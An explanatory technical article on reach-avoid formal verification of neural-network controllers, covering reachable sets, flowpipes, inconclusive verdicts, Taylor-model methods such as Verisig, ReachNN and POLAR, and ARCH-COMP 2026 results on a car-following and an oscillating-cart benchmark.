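# Reach-avoid verification of neural-network controllers: flowpipes, noisy initial conditions and inconclusive verdicts

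## What is verified, and what the three verdicts mean

Reach-avoid verification is a type of formal verification that attempts to prove mathematically that a physical system controlled by a neural network will reach a goal without entering an unsafe region on the way. Engineers know the system's starting state only up to some error, so the proof must cover every starting state within that error. A verification tool returns one of three verdicts: the requirement holds, it fails, or the computation leaves the question open.

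In aviation, engineers normally break the requirements on an aircraft down into a complete specification for each component, then check each component against its own. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, explain why this fails for a neural network. The network's intended behavior is defined mostly by example data, which cover only isolated points, and training does not ensure correct behavior even where a full specification exists. They therefore place the requirement on the system as a whole.

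### The closed loop and its initial set

In one test problem from the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), a car follows another car that suddenly slows down. The plant, meaning the physical system under control, consists of the two cars. Its six state variables are the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The controller is a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons. Its inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap, the following car's speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, and its only output is a commanded acceleration.

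The network does not act continuously. Every 0.1 seconds it reads the state and computes a new command, and that command stays constant until the next reading. This arrangement is called sample-and-hold. In symbols, if the plant obeys the differential equation x′ = f(x, u), the network computes the function N and the period is h, then

u(t) = N(x(kh)) for kh ≤ t < (k+1)h.

The plant and controller form a closed loop, each feeding the other. Details of the model vary between papers. Clavière and colleagues allow the network up to one period to compute, so a command takes effect one reading late. Other work models the plant itself in discrete steps and ignores what happens between them.

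The following car starts at a position between 10 and 11 with a speed between 30 and 30.2, and the leading car starts between 90 and 110 with a speed between 32 and 32.2. Both accelerations are zero. The initial set is the box that these ranges form in the state space. It can represent measurement error (a sensor misjudges the distance) or placement error (the cars are not quite where the plan puts them), and its width is the size of the error. The points in the box have no probabilities attached, so a proof has to cover the corners as fully as the centre. Errors that recur at every reading have to be treated separately inside the loop, as *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) does.

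In the car example, the distance must stay at or above 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed for 5 seconds. The distance starts between 79 and 100, well above the initial required minimum of just over 52. A tool has to establish whether the distance still meets the requirement throughout the 50 rounds of the loop.

### Reachable sets and flowpipes

After t seconds, each starting state in the box has led to one particular state. All of these together are the reachable set at time t, written R(t). In a model with discrete steps the reachable sets follow from a simple recursion:

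R(0) = X₀ and R(t+1) = f(R(t)),

where X₀ is the initial set and f now stands for one full round of the loop, network and plant together.

A flowpipe covers the infinitely many instants in five seconds with a finite chain of sets. Each set contains every state that any trajectory occupies during one short interval, and the intervals leave no gaps. Clavière and colleagues fault an earlier analysis of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft because it computed reachable states only at discrete instants. In their own model, the two aircraft fly at 700 and 600 feet per second, the controller acts once a second, and a collision means a separation below 500 feet. In a head-on encounter, the aircraft close by 1,300 feet between controller actions. The collision circle is 1,000 feet across, so an intruder can enter and leave it between two consecutive actions.

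### The requirement in symbols

Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, write the reach-avoid specification as two conditions on the reachable sets. With a goal set G, an unsafe set A(t) that may move over time, and a final time T, they are

R(T) ⊆ G,

R(t) ∩ A(t) = ∅ for every t from 0 to T.

The first condition requires the whole reachable set to lie in the goal at the end, and the second requires that no reachable set ever meet the unsafe set. The car example has only the second condition. Hu and colleagues work in discrete steps, so their t takes whole-number values. With a continuous plant, t covers every instant, and the sets of a flowpipe replace R(t) in the second condition.

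The first condition is stricter than many tasks need because it fixes the time of arrival. In one ARCH-COMP problem, a robot must indeed be in its goal region at 6 seconds. Two others require only that the system reach the goal within a time limit, which is 5 seconds for an oscillating cart and 10 seconds for a unicycle model of a car. Applied to each trajectory separately, this weaker requirement means that for every starting state there is some time t ≤ T with x(t) in G, and that time may differ between starting states.

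Two carts rolling at speed 1 towards a goal that stretches from 10 to 11 illustrate the difference. The first starts at 0 and is in the goal from t = 10 to t = 11. The second starts at 3 and is in the goal from t = 7 to t = 8. Both reach the goal, but they are never in it at the same time. A test that requires the entire reachable set to lie in the goal at a single moment would therefore fail, although the weaker requirement holds.

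To verify arrival at a fixed time, an analyst checks that the whole computed set lies inside the goal at that time. For arrival at some time up to T, inclusion at any one instant in that period is sufficient but not necessary. Overlap between the flowpipe and the goal is not enough for either, since a single early trajectory can cause it. If trajectories arrive at different times, the analyst can divide the initial set and look for a separate moment of inclusion for each piece. The analyst can also discard, at each step, the part of the computed set that already lies in the goal; if nothing remains before T, every trajectory has arrived. In the unicycle problem, the tool JuliaReach needed neither method to handle the time window, because simulations reached the goal only at the last moment. Its developers tested inclusion at exactly 10 seconds, after splitting the initial set into 21 boxes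 for precision.

Another choice is whether a trajectory must keep avoiding the unsafe set after it reaches the target. In the model of Clavière and colleagues it need not, because a run ends when it enters the target. Temporal logic, a notation for requirements over time, can express both versions using operators described in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026). "Always not unsafe, and eventually in the goal" requires the trajectory to avoid the unsafe set throughout, while "not unsafe until in the goal" requires this only until arrival. In some problems the trajectory must also stay in the goal for a set period. For example, a controller that balances a pole on a cart has to hold it upright from second 8 to second 10, so every set of the flowpipe over those two seconds must lie inside the goal.

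### Why tools do not compute the exact set

Both conditions would be routine to test if R(t) were available, but it is available only in special cases. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove that when the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can decide for every closed loop whether it ever reaches a given target. The plant in their proof simply returns the network's output as the next state. The network simulates a two-counter machine, a minimal computer whose instructions can add one to a counter, subtract one from it, or jump to another line if it is zero. The state holds the current line number and the two counter values, and each pass through the network carries out one instruction. The target is the set of states at the stop instruction's line number. The loop therefore reaches the target exactly when the machine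 halts, and it is a classical result that no algorithm decides halting for all such machines. The initial set in this construction is a single point, so the problem is undecidable even without uncertainty about the initial state.

A reach-avoid requirement has a time limit, which removes this obstacle. A ReLU neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of these neurons maps a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, to a finite union of polyhedra. If each step of the plant does the same, the exact reachable set after N steps is computable in principle, but the number of polyhedra can grow with every pass. Schilling and Zimmermann note that even for one pass through a ReLU network without a plant, deciding whether some input from one polyhedron gives an output in another is NP-complete, which means that no known method does so quickly in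 all cases.

With a nonlinear plant, the reachable set generally can't be computed exactly, even in principle. The image of a box under equations with sines and products is no longer a union of polyhedra, and the differential equations seldom have a closed-form solution. *ReachNN* (2019) cites proofs that reachability is undecidable for most nonlinear systems. For linear systems without a network, *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) presents an algorithm that keeps its computed set within any error the user chooses, measured by the greatest distance from a point of one set to the other set, and refines it until it has proved or disproved the specification. Such refinement may also help a great deal for a nonlinear loop with a network, but there is no comparable guarantee that it will reach an answer.

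### From computed sets to verdicts

Tools therefore work with sets that bracket the reachable set. An over-approximation O(t) is certain to contain it, and an under-approximation I(t) is certain to lie inside it:

I(t) ⊆ R(t) ⊆ O(t).

Over- and under-approximations are also called outer and inner approximations. A one-dimensional example shows what each can be used to prove. Suppose a system squares a starting value that lies anywhere between 2 and 3. The true reachable interval is [4, 9]. Bounds on the slope of the squaring function give the over-approximation [3.25, 9.25] and the under-approximation [4.25, 8.25]. Now consider four cases, each with a different threshold at which the unsafe set begins.

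| Unsafe values | Truth | Over-approximation | Under-approximation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 and up | safe | misses the unsafe set | misses | verified |
| 9.1 and up | safe | overlaps | misses | inconclusive |
| 8.5 and up | unsafe | overlaps | misses | inconclusive |
| 8 and up | unsafe | overlaps | overlaps | falsified |

With the threshold at 9.5, the over-approximation contains no unsafe values, so neither does the smaller true set. With the threshold at 8, every value from 8 to 8.25 is unsafe and is reached from some starting value. The system is safe with the threshold at 9.1 and unsafe with it at 8.5, but in both cases the larger interval overlaps the unsafe set and the smaller one does not, so no rule based on these two intervals could tell the cases apart.

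An under-approximation that misses the unsafe set thus proves nothing, because the part of the reachable set it leaves out may contain unsafe states. An over-approximation that partly overlaps the unsafe set proves nothing either, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that no trajectory reaches. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, say that over-approximations offer "one-sided guarantees". Hu and colleagues likewise note that their two conditions, with over-approximations in place of the exact sets, are sufficient for the specification but not necessary. Much of the field's effort therefore goes into making over-approximations tighter. With the threshold at 9.1, an over-approximation ending at 9.05 would have given a proof instead of an inconclusive verdict.

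The simplest under-approximation is a batch of simulations. Runs from 2.1, 2.5 and 2.9 end at 4.41, 6.25 and 8.41, which are three points in the true interval. All three stay below the threshold of 8.5, but the system is unsafe, because a run from 2.95 ends at about 8.70 and violates the requirement. An inconclusive verdict therefore describes the result of a particular computation, and a tighter set or a better-chosen run may resolve it. Clavière and colleagues note that falsification, the search for a violating trajectory, can show that a system is unsafe but never that it is safe, so no number of runs that stay clear of the unsafe set can prove safety.

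A simulation does not give an exact point of the reachable set, because a computer solves the differential equation only approximately. The developers of the tool CORA therefore simulate random runs first and, when one violates the specification, repeat it with reachability analysis, which also encloses the numerical error. JuliaReach likewise starts from a single initial point and computes sets around the trajectory. If one of these sets lies wholly outside the safe region, the true trajectory does too. An over-approximation can therefore prove a violation if it lies entirely within the unsafe set, but not if the two only partly overlap.

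For a goal at a fixed time, the test is inclusion instead of avoidance. In the squaring example, a goal of [3, 9.5] is verified because it contains the over-approximation. A goal of [5, 10] is falsified because 4.25 belongs to the under-approximation but lies outside the goal. A goal of [4, 9] is met exactly, but the verdict is inconclusive because these two approximations are not tight enough to prove it. If each trajectory may reach the goal at its own time, falsification requires one starting state whose trajectory stays outside the goal for the whole period. It is not enough for the under-approximations to extend outside the goal at every instant, since different trajectories may be outside at different instants.

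A reach-avoid specification is verified only if both the reach part and the avoid part are verified, and it is falsified if either part fails. In *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems*, Goubault and Putot examine which properties inner and outer sets can prove, including reach-avoid properties, and extend the question to systems under disturbance. Their tool, described in *RINO*, computes both kinds of set for control loops with neural networks, provided that the activation functions are differentiable.

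### Robustness tests

Each verdict applies to one initial set. A robustness test repeats the verification over larger initial sets, each containing the one before, to find how much error the controller tolerates. It can also use growing disturbances. The plant, controller, time limit and specification stay fixed.

The true answers in such a series can change only once. Enlarging the box adds trajectories and removes none, so a requirement on all trajectories can go from true to false but never back. Computed verdicts do not always follow this pattern. In the table below, the starting values are 2.5 plus or minus a radius, the system still squares them, values of 8.5 and up are unsafe, and the two approximations come from the same method as before.

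| Radius | Largest true value | Top of over-approximation | Top of under-approximation | Truth | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.84 | 7.93 | 7.57 | safe | verified |
| 0.4 | 8.41 | 8.57 | 7.93 | safe | inconclusive |
| 0.5 | 9.00 | 9.25 | 8.25 | unsafe | inconclusive |
| 0.6 | 9.61 | 9.97 | 8.53 | unsafe | falsified |
| 2.0 | 20.25 | 24.25 | 8.25 | unsafe | inconclusive |

The system is safe up to a radius of about 0.415 and unsafe beyond it. The method proves safety up to about 0.39 and detects the violation from about 0.59, and between those radii its verdict is inconclusive. The verdict is inconclusive again at radius 2, because the slope varies too much over so wide a range for the under-approximation to remain useful. This does not matter if radius 0.6 has already been falsified, because the violating trajectory also starts in every larger box. A safety proof for one box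 also holds for every smaller box inside it. A robustness test therefore gives a bracket from the largest verified radius to the smallest falsified radius. If one tool verifies a box and another falsifies a smaller box inside it, then one of them is wrong or they have analysed different systems.

### The ARCH-COMP competition

Much of the public evidence on what tools can prove comes from ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition attached to a yearly workshop on the verification of continuous and hybrid systems. Its category for systems with neural-network controllers ran for the eighth time in 2026, when developers applied four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, to 12 benchmark problems. Each team submits its tool as a self-contained software package, and all packages run on the same server, so differences in computing time do not come from the hardware, though they may come from the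 programming language. Sasaki and colleagues state that the aim is not to rank the results. Teams set their own parameters for each problem and need not attempt every problem, and the choice of problems may favour some tools over others. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

For every attempted instance, the report gives a computing time and a verdict of verified, falsified or unknown. All four tools verify the car-following problem, in 0.12 to 3.2 seconds, though immrax treats the network as acting continuously instead of by sample-and-hold, so its proof applies to a slightly different loop. CORA's results for 2026 cover 23 instances, of which 14 are verified, 7 falsified and 2 unknown. One of the 14, the pole on a cart, is marked with an asterisk because the proof holds only for an initial set with each side cut to 40 per cent of its length. JuliaReach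 also has a proof for a reduced initial set in the quadrotor problem, but its developers list that problem as unknown.

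## An oscillating cart: building a flowpipe step by step

The oscillating cart in the ARCH-COMP problem set is called TORA, short for "translational oscillations by a rotational actuator". A spring ties the cart to a wall, and the cart rolls without friction. Inside it, a weight on the end of an arm turns about an axis, and turning this weight is the controller's only way of moving the cart. The state consists of the cart's position x₁ and velocity x₂, and the arm's angle x₃ and angular velocity x₄. The control input u is the arm's angular acceleration. Sasaki and colleagues give the equations as

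x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ + 0.1 sin(x₃), x₃′ = x₄, x₄′ = u.

The sine is the only nonlinear term in the plant, and it is small. Without it, the first two equations describe an ordinary spring, and the point (x₁, x₂) circles the origin clockwise once every 2π (about 6.28) seconds. The weight can change the cart's acceleration by at most 0.1, so a controller can change this circular path only gradually.

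The competition sets two tasks for the cart. One controller must keep the state inside a large box, and two others must bring the cart to a target.

| | Stay in the box | Reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers | one, with three ReLU hidden layers | two, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons |
| Time between readings | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| Initial x₁ | 0.6 to 0.7 | −0.77 to −0.75 |
| Initial x₂ | −0.7 to −0.6 | −0.45 to −0.43 |
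| Initial x₃ | −0.4 to −0.3 | 0.51 to 0.54 |
| Initial x₄ | 0.5 to 0.6 | −0.3 to −0.28 |
| Requirement | all four variables between −2 and 2 for 20 s | x₁ between −0.1 and 0.2 and x₂ between −0.9 and −0.6 within 5 s |

The two controllers for the second task are called "sigmoid" and "tanh", after two smooth S-shaped activation functions. Sasaki and colleagues describe the tanh controller inconsistently. In their problem description, both networks have sigmoid hidden layers and a tanh output, but in their results they refer to a "ReLU/tanh" controller.

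In the second task, with no force from the weight, the spring would carry the centre of the initial box to a position of 0.21 and a velocity of −0.85 after 5 seconds, which is just outside the target. The controller has to supply a small correction, and the computed sets have to be tight enough to show that it does.

### Why boxes fail

The simplest way to build a flowpipe is to enclose the state in a box, compute where the box goes during a short time step, enclose the result in a new box, and repeat. The method is sound because every box contains the true reachable set, but it is useless for the cart, even without the sine term and the network.

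The position and velocity ranges of the first task form a square with sides of 0.1. In π/4 seconds, about 0.79, the spring turns this square by 45 degrees. The turned square is the same size, but the smallest upright box around it has sides √2 times as long. The next step starts from that larger box, turns it by another 45 degrees and encloses it again. After eight steps the sides have grown by a factor of (√2)⁸ = 16, from 0.1 to 1.6, although the true square has made one full turn and is back where it started. After 11 steps, or 8.6 seconds, the box is about 4.5 wide and no longer fits between −2 and 2, so this method cannot complete the proof for 20 seconds.

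This growth is called the wrapping effect. Shortening the steps, which usually reduces numerical error, makes it worse here. A turn by a small angle θ multiplies the sides by cos θ + sin θ. With 16 steps of 22.5 degrees, the sides grow by a factor of about 1.31 per step and 72 per full turn. As the steps shrink further, the factor per turn approaches e^(2π), about 535.

For a purely linear system, the tool can avoid this problem by multiplying the steps' matrices together, applying the product to the original box, and drawing a new box only at the end. The eight rotations multiply to the identity, so the final box is the initial one. This doesn't work directly for the cart, because no matrix exactly describes the sine in its equations or the neural network in its loop.

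Boxes also discard the connection between the state and the control command, so they lose the information that the controller opposes the deviation. Suppose that x lies between −1 and 1 and a controller returns u = −x. Then x + u is always zero, but a box records only that x and u each lie between −1 and 1, so the tool can only bound the sum between −2 and 2.

Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan measured the effect of this on the cart in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (2019). They combined two existing tools: Flow\*, which computes flowpipes for differential equations, and Sherlock, which computes the range of a network's output. At every reading, Sherlock passed Flow\* only an interval for u. The initial box had sides of only 0.01, but after two of the 20 control periods the computed set was too large to continue. The same combination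 failed on every benchmark in their comparison. Flow\* does not itself reduce the plant's state to boxes, so the failure came from passing it only an interval for u.

### Taylor models

Flow\* represents sets by Taylor models. A Taylor model of a function f on a domain D is a pair (p, I), where p is a polynomial and I is an interval called the remainder, such that

f(s) ∈ p(s) + I for every s in D.

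The polynomial p follows the function f closely, and the remainder covers the remaining error. For reachability, f takes an initial state to the state at some later time. It usually has no closed formula, but it can still have a Taylor model. Despite the name, p need not be a Taylor expansion, and any polynomial works if the remainder is wide enough to cover the error.

Tools calculate with Taylor models much as one calculates with numbers. To add two of them, one adds the polynomials and adds the remainders. Multiplication needs more care, because the product of two polynomials has a higher degree than either. A tool fixes a maximum degree, called the order, and moves all terms above it into the remainder. If r is the sum of those terms and B(·) is an interval that contains a polynomial's range, the product of (p, I) and (q, J) is

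( pq − r, I·B(q) + B(p)·J + I·J + B(r) ).

For example, let s lie between −1 and 1, and multiply 2 + s + [−0.1, 0.1] by 1 + s + [−0.1, 0.1]. The polynomials multiply to 2 + 3s + s². The first remainder times the second polynomial's range, [0, 2], gives [−0.2, 0.2]. The second remainder times the first polynomial's range, [1, 3], gives [−0.3, 0.3], and the two remainders multiply to [−0.01, 0.01]. These three intervals add up to [−0.51, 0.51], so the result at order 2 is 2 + 3s + s² + [−0.51, 0.51]. At order 1, the term s², which ranges from 0 to 1, also goes into the remainder, and the result is 2 + 3s + [−0.51, 1.51].

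Subtraction shows the advantage of Taylor models over boxes. Subtracting one Taylor model s + [−0.1, 0.1] from another with the same form gives [−0.2, 0.2], because the polynomials cancel. Interval arithmetic uses only the range of each quantity, [−1.1, 1.1], and returns [−2.2, 2.2]. For a smooth function such as sine, a tool substitutes the Taylor model into an expansion of the function and adds a bound on the expansion's error.

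### From a differential equation to a polynomial

A Taylor model for one time step comes from a reformulation of the differential equation. A function x(t) solves x′ = f(x, u) from the starting state x₀ exactly when

x(t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(τ), u) dτ.

The right-hand side defines an operation that turns one candidate function into another, and the true solution is the function that this operation leaves unchanged. Picard iteration starts from the constant function x₀ and applies the operation repeatedly. Each pass corrects the coefficient of at least one more power of t, and the tool stops at the chosen order.

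The polynomial p is only an approximation. To obtain a guarantee, the tool guesses a remainder I, applies the operation once more to p + I in Taylor-model arithmetic, and writes the result as p + J. If J lies inside I, the operation maps every function enclosed by p + I to a function also enclosed by p + I. By a fixed-point theorem, the operation leaves at least one of these functions unchanged. Since the differential equation has only one solution from each starting state, that function is the true trajectory. If J is not contained in I, the tool tries a larger guess or a shorter time step.

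### One step by hand

The first tenth of a second of the "stay in the box" task is short enough to work through. Dutta and colleagues publish the polynomial that they fitted to a 300-neuron network on this initial box. Leaving out the quadratic terms, whose coefficients are all below 0.001, it reads

u ≈ 0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄.

The full polynomial is provably within 0.0178 of the network everywhere in the box. Widening the bound to 0.02 also covers the terms left out here.

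Four parameters s₁ to s₄, each between −1 and 1, describe the starting state: x₁ = 0.65 + 0.05s₁, x₂ = −0.65 + 0.05s₂, x₃ = −0.35 + 0.05s₃ and x₄ = 0.55 + 0.05s₄. Substituting them gives the command as a Taylor model:

u = 0.012 + 0.0505s₁ + 0.027s₂ − 0.0345s₃ − 0.105s₄ + [−0.02, 0.02].

The command stays constant during the step, so the arm's equations have exact solutions. Its angular velocity at time t is x₄(0) + tu, and at t = 0.1 this is

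x₄ = 0.5512 + 0.00505s₁ + 0.0027s₂ − 0.00345s₃ + 0.0395s₄ + [−0.002, 0.002].

The coefficient of s₄ has fallen from 0.05 to 0.0395 because the network brakes a fast arm harder than a slow one. The range of x₄ is now 0.105 wide, up from 0.1 at the start. Interval arithmetic would allow any value of u between −0.225 and 0.249 regardless of the arm's speed, which would make the range of x₄ 0.147 wide.

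The cart needs the Picard iteration. During this step the arm's angle stays between −0.4 and −0.238, so 0.1 sin(x₃) lies in −0.031 + [−0.008, 0.008]. (A tool would use a polynomial here too. The constant keeps the arithmetic short.) Write a and b for the cart's starting position and velocity. The first pass gives

x₁ = a + bt, x₂ = b − (a + 0.031)t,

and the second gives

x₁ = a + bt − (a + 0.031)t²/2, x₂ = b − (a + 0.031)t − bt²/2.

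We stop there and guess a remainder of ±0.0005 for both variables. Another pass leaves an extra t³ term in the velocity, which is at most 0.00013. It also multiplies the uncertainty in the acceleration, 0.0005 + 0.008, by the step length of 0.1. The sum is [−0.00085, 0.00098], which is larger than the guess, so the check fails. With a guess of ±0.002, the same pass gives [−0.0002, 0.00032] for the position and [−0.0010, 0.0012] for the velocity. Both intervals lie inside the guess, which validates the step. They can also replace the guess, since the true trajectory must lie within them.

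| Variable | At the start | After 0.1 s, by hand | After 0.1 s, Dutta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | [0.6, 0.7] | [0.526, 0.637] | [0.53, 0.63] |
| x₂ | [−0.7, −0.6] | [−0.771, −0.658] | [−0.77, −0.66] |
| x₃ | [−0.4, −0.3] | [−0.350, −0.240] | [−0.35, −0.24] |
| x₄ | [0.5, 0.6] | [0.498, 0.604] | [0.49, 0.60] |

The published values have two decimals and agree with the hand calculation to within 0.01.

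The boxes in this table serve only for comparison with a specification. Starting the next step from the polynomials in s₁ to s₄ instead limits the wrapping effect. For the spring alone, the polynomials would turn with the square and return almost to where they began after a full turn. The polynomials also keep time as a variable, so letting t run from 0 to 0.1 gives the flowpipe's segment for the whole step.

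The tool builds the whole flowpipe by repeating this in two nested loops. At each reading, it computes a Taylor model for the command from the Taylor model of the current state. It then integrates the plant in several short steps, holding that command constant, and passes the state at the end of the period to the next reading. For the cart, Dutta and colleagues used steps of 0.1 seconds and polynomials of order 4. Twenty readings one second apart give 200 segments, and the requirement holds if the range of every segment lies between −2 and 2.

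However, the remainders are still intervals, so they are subject to the wrapping effect. If they grow large enough to dominate the polynomials, the Taylor model is no better than a box. Dutta and colleagues therefore used an option in Flow\* that applies the matrix method used for the rotating square to the errors. It stores up to 200 earlier remainders, together with the linear maps applied to them since, instead of enclosing each one afresh at every step.

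### Fitting a polynomial to the network

The hand calculation started from a known formula for u. A tool has to produce such a formula at every reading, with a proven error bound, for a network that may have hundreds of neurons. The methods of the following years differ mainly in how they do this.

Dutta and colleagues evaluate the network at many points of the current set and fit a polynomial to the outputs by least squares, with a penalty on large coefficients. The polynomial may fit poorly between the sampled points, so the error bound requires a separate proof. Searching directly for the largest gap between the network and the polynomial is a nonlinear optimisation problem with an integer variable for each ReLU neuron, and they judged it too large for existing solvers even with tiny networks.

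They therefore use an intermediate function made of flat pieces. Starting from a point in the domain, the algorithm replaces the polynomial with its tangent plane and enlarges a box around the point until the two would differ by more than a set tolerance. It repeats this in uncovered parts of the domain until the boxes cover everything. The replacement is then piecewise linear, like the network, so a solver for mixed-integer linear programs (linear optimisation with some variables restricted to whole numbers) can bound the gap between them. Adding the tolerance to this bound gives the error bound for the original polynomial.

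For the cart, this took at most 86 flat pieces at any one reading. The error bound was 0.018 at the first reading and never more than 0.068 during the run. The computation covered the full 20-second run from the initial box with sides of 0.1, with a small disturbance added to the control input. It took 37 seconds on a laptop, 80 per cent of it in the solver. The simpler combination had failed after two readings on a box a tenth as wide in each direction.

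Only the polynomial part of the network's response keeps its dependence on the initial state. The fit expresses the command u in terms of the current state, which is already a polynomial in s₁ to s₄, so substitution gives u in terms of the starting point. The kinks of the ReLU functions go into the remainder. Dutta and colleagues name two situations in which this is not enough. A low-degree polynomial fits badly on a large initial set, and the method may not control the growth of the error where trajectories move apart before they come together again.

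### Rewriting the sigmoid as a differential equation

Verisig, another tool from the same period, avoids approximating the network at all. The sigmoid function is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and its slope is σ(1 − σ). For a fixed input x, let y start at ½ and follow the equation

y′ = x·y(1 − y)

for one unit of artificial time. The solution is y(τ) = σ(τx), so at τ = 1 it equals σ(x) exactly. For tanh, the equation y′ = x(1 − y²) with a start at 0 does the same. Each neuron thus becomes a small differential equation, and the whole closed loop becomes a hybrid automaton, a system that switches between several sets of differential equations. A flowpipe tool that can handle the plant can then handle the controller as well.

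The rewriting loses no information about the initial state, since the new system is equivalent to the old one. Losses occur only later, when the flowpipe tool encloses the solutions. With Taylor models, the polynomial dependence on s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄ is carried through every neuron. However, *ReachNN* warns that the resulting automaton can become prohibitively large. The method also excludes ReLU networks, because it relies on differentiable activation functions.

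### Bernstein polynomials

Sherlock was designed for ReLU networks and Verisig for sigmoid and tanh networks, so neither could handle a network that mixed ReLU with sigmoid or tanh. ReachNN requires only that the network be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that, for some constant L, the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. Networks built from any combination of these functions satisfy this.

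The method evaluates the network on a regular grid and uses the values as coefficients of a Bernstein polynomial. With a single input between 0 and 1 and degree d, the polynomial is

B(x) = Σₖ f(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ(1 − x)^(d−k), with k running from 0 to d,

where C(d, k) is the binomial coefficient. It is a weighted average of the network's values at the grid points, with most of the weight on points near x. With several inputs, the polynomial uses products of such weights. As the degree rises, it approaches any continuous function as closely as desired.

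There are two ways to bound the error. The first is a formula that gives a bound in advance from L, the degrees and the width of the domain, but this bound is very loose. The initial box of the "stay" task has sides of 0.1. With L = 2.5 (roughly the steepest slope of the polynomial fitted by Dutta and colleagues) and degree 2 in each variable, the formula gives 0.18, ten times the error they proved for their own quadratic fit. The second way is to divide the domain into small cells and measure the gap between network and polynomial at the centre of each cell. Since L limits how fast both functions can change, the gap elsewhere in the cell can exceed the measured one only by an amount that shrinks with the cell.

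The second bound converges to the true error, but the number of cells grows quickly with the number of inputs. Keeping the allowance at 0.01 in the same example requires 50 divisions on each of the four sides, or 6.25 million cells for a single reading. ReachNN evaluates the cells in parallel to save time.

Like the regression method, ReachNN preserves the dependence on the initial state. It computes its polynomial over a box around the current set, but the box determines only where the fit has to hold. ReachNN then substitutes the Taylor model of the state, not the box, into the polynomial and adds the approximation error to the remainder.

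In 2019 the developers of ReachNN compared it with Sherlock and Verisig, using four alternative controllers on one test system with two state variables. For the ReLU controller, both ReachNN and Sherlock proved that the system reaches the target, ReachNN in 3,184 seconds and Sherlock in 41. For the sigmoid controller, ReachNN succeeded in 779 seconds, while Verisig's sets began to blow up after 22 control steps. Neither tool succeeded with the tanh controller. Only ReachNN could handle the controller with both ReLU and tanh neurons, which it verified in 589 seconds. On another system, Verisig needed 27 seconds for a sigmoid network and ReachNN 1,467. ReachNN therefore handled more kinds of network but needed much more computing time. The test set also included the cart, with the same initial box and target as the competition's current "reach" task.

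### Layer by layer

Regression and Bernstein approximation of the whole network both require sampling its input space, which is practical only for a few dimensions. In *POLAR*, Huang, Fan and colleagues instead pass the Taylor model through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron's activation function has only one input, however many state variables the plant has, so the method needs no high-dimensional grid.

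For each layer, POLAR multiplies the incoming Taylor models by the weights and adds the biases, which Taylor-model arithmetic does directly. It then finds the range of each neuron's input, approximates the activation function on that range by a polynomial, and bounds the error. Finally, it substitutes the neuron's input into this polynomial and passes the result to the next layer. The variables remain s₁ to s₄ throughout, so the command is a polynomial in the initial state plus a remainder.

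POLAR can approximate activation functions with a Taylor expansion or a Bernstein polynomial. Bernstein polynomials also work for ReLU, which has no Taylor expansion at zero because it has a kink there. Huang and colleagues point out that the polynomial closer to the activation function does not always give the smaller remainder after substitution, so the tool tries both and keeps the better result.

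Its successor treats ReLU more precisely. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, use the fact that ReLU is convex. A Bernstein polynomial of a convex function never falls below the function, and for ReLU the gap is greatest at the kink, so evaluating the polynomial at zero gives the exact error without any sampling. On the range from −1 to 1, the polynomial of degree 2 is (x + 1)²/4. At zero it equals 0.25, while ReLU is 0. Lowering the polynomial by half the gap gives the Taylor model

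(x + 1)²/4 − 0.125 + [−0.125, 0.125].

A straight line treated the same way would need a remainder twice as wide. On one ReLU benchmark with three state variables, POLAR-Express took 1.8 seconds, compared with 7.1 for POLAR, and also produced tighter sets.

The wrapping effect also occurs inside the network. Each layer multiplies the remainders by a weight matrix, and boxing them after every layer makes them grow, just as the rotating square did. POLAR and POLAR-Express keep a remainder from an early layer in symbolic form, as an interval and the product of the matrices applied to it since, and evaluate it once at the end. Wang and colleagues note that computing time then grows quadratically rather than linearly with the number of layers.

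Substituting any one starting state into a segment's polynomial and adding the remainder gives a set that is guaranteed to contain the actual trajectory from that state at every moment of the segment. A chain of boxes can't provide this, because each box only encloses all the trajectories together. If there are disturbances, the same starting state can lead to different trajectories, and the remainder has to cover the differences between them.

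Wang and colleagues use this property to divide the existing tools into two groups. Verisig 2.0 and POLAR-Express enclose the function that leads from the initial state to the later one. CORA, JuliaReach, RINO and the older tool NNV enclose only the range of states. CORA is a less obvious case because its sets (polynomial zonotopes, a curved relative of the zonotope) are also built from polynomials, but the variables in those polynomials are not those of the initial state. Wang and colleagues think the first group copes better with large initial sets, long time spans and nonlinear plants, but needs more computation. They compared POLAR-Express, which they developed, with six other tools and report that it was the most efficient and gave the tightest sets. The comparison used the versions available in 2023, so it does not rank the current ones.

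### The cart in the 2026 competition

None of the tools from Sherlock to POLAR-Express took part in 2026. Four other tools did, and they attempted 11 of the 12 possible combinations of tool and controller. All 11 attempts ended in a proof.

| Tool | Stay, ReLU | Reach, tanh | Reach, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 9.0 s | 2.4 s | 4.7 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.9 s (12 pieces) | 5.9 s | 7.1 s |
| immrax | no result | 0.04 s | 0.04 s |
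| JuliaReach | 65.6 s (240 pieces) | 0.12 s | 0.15 s |

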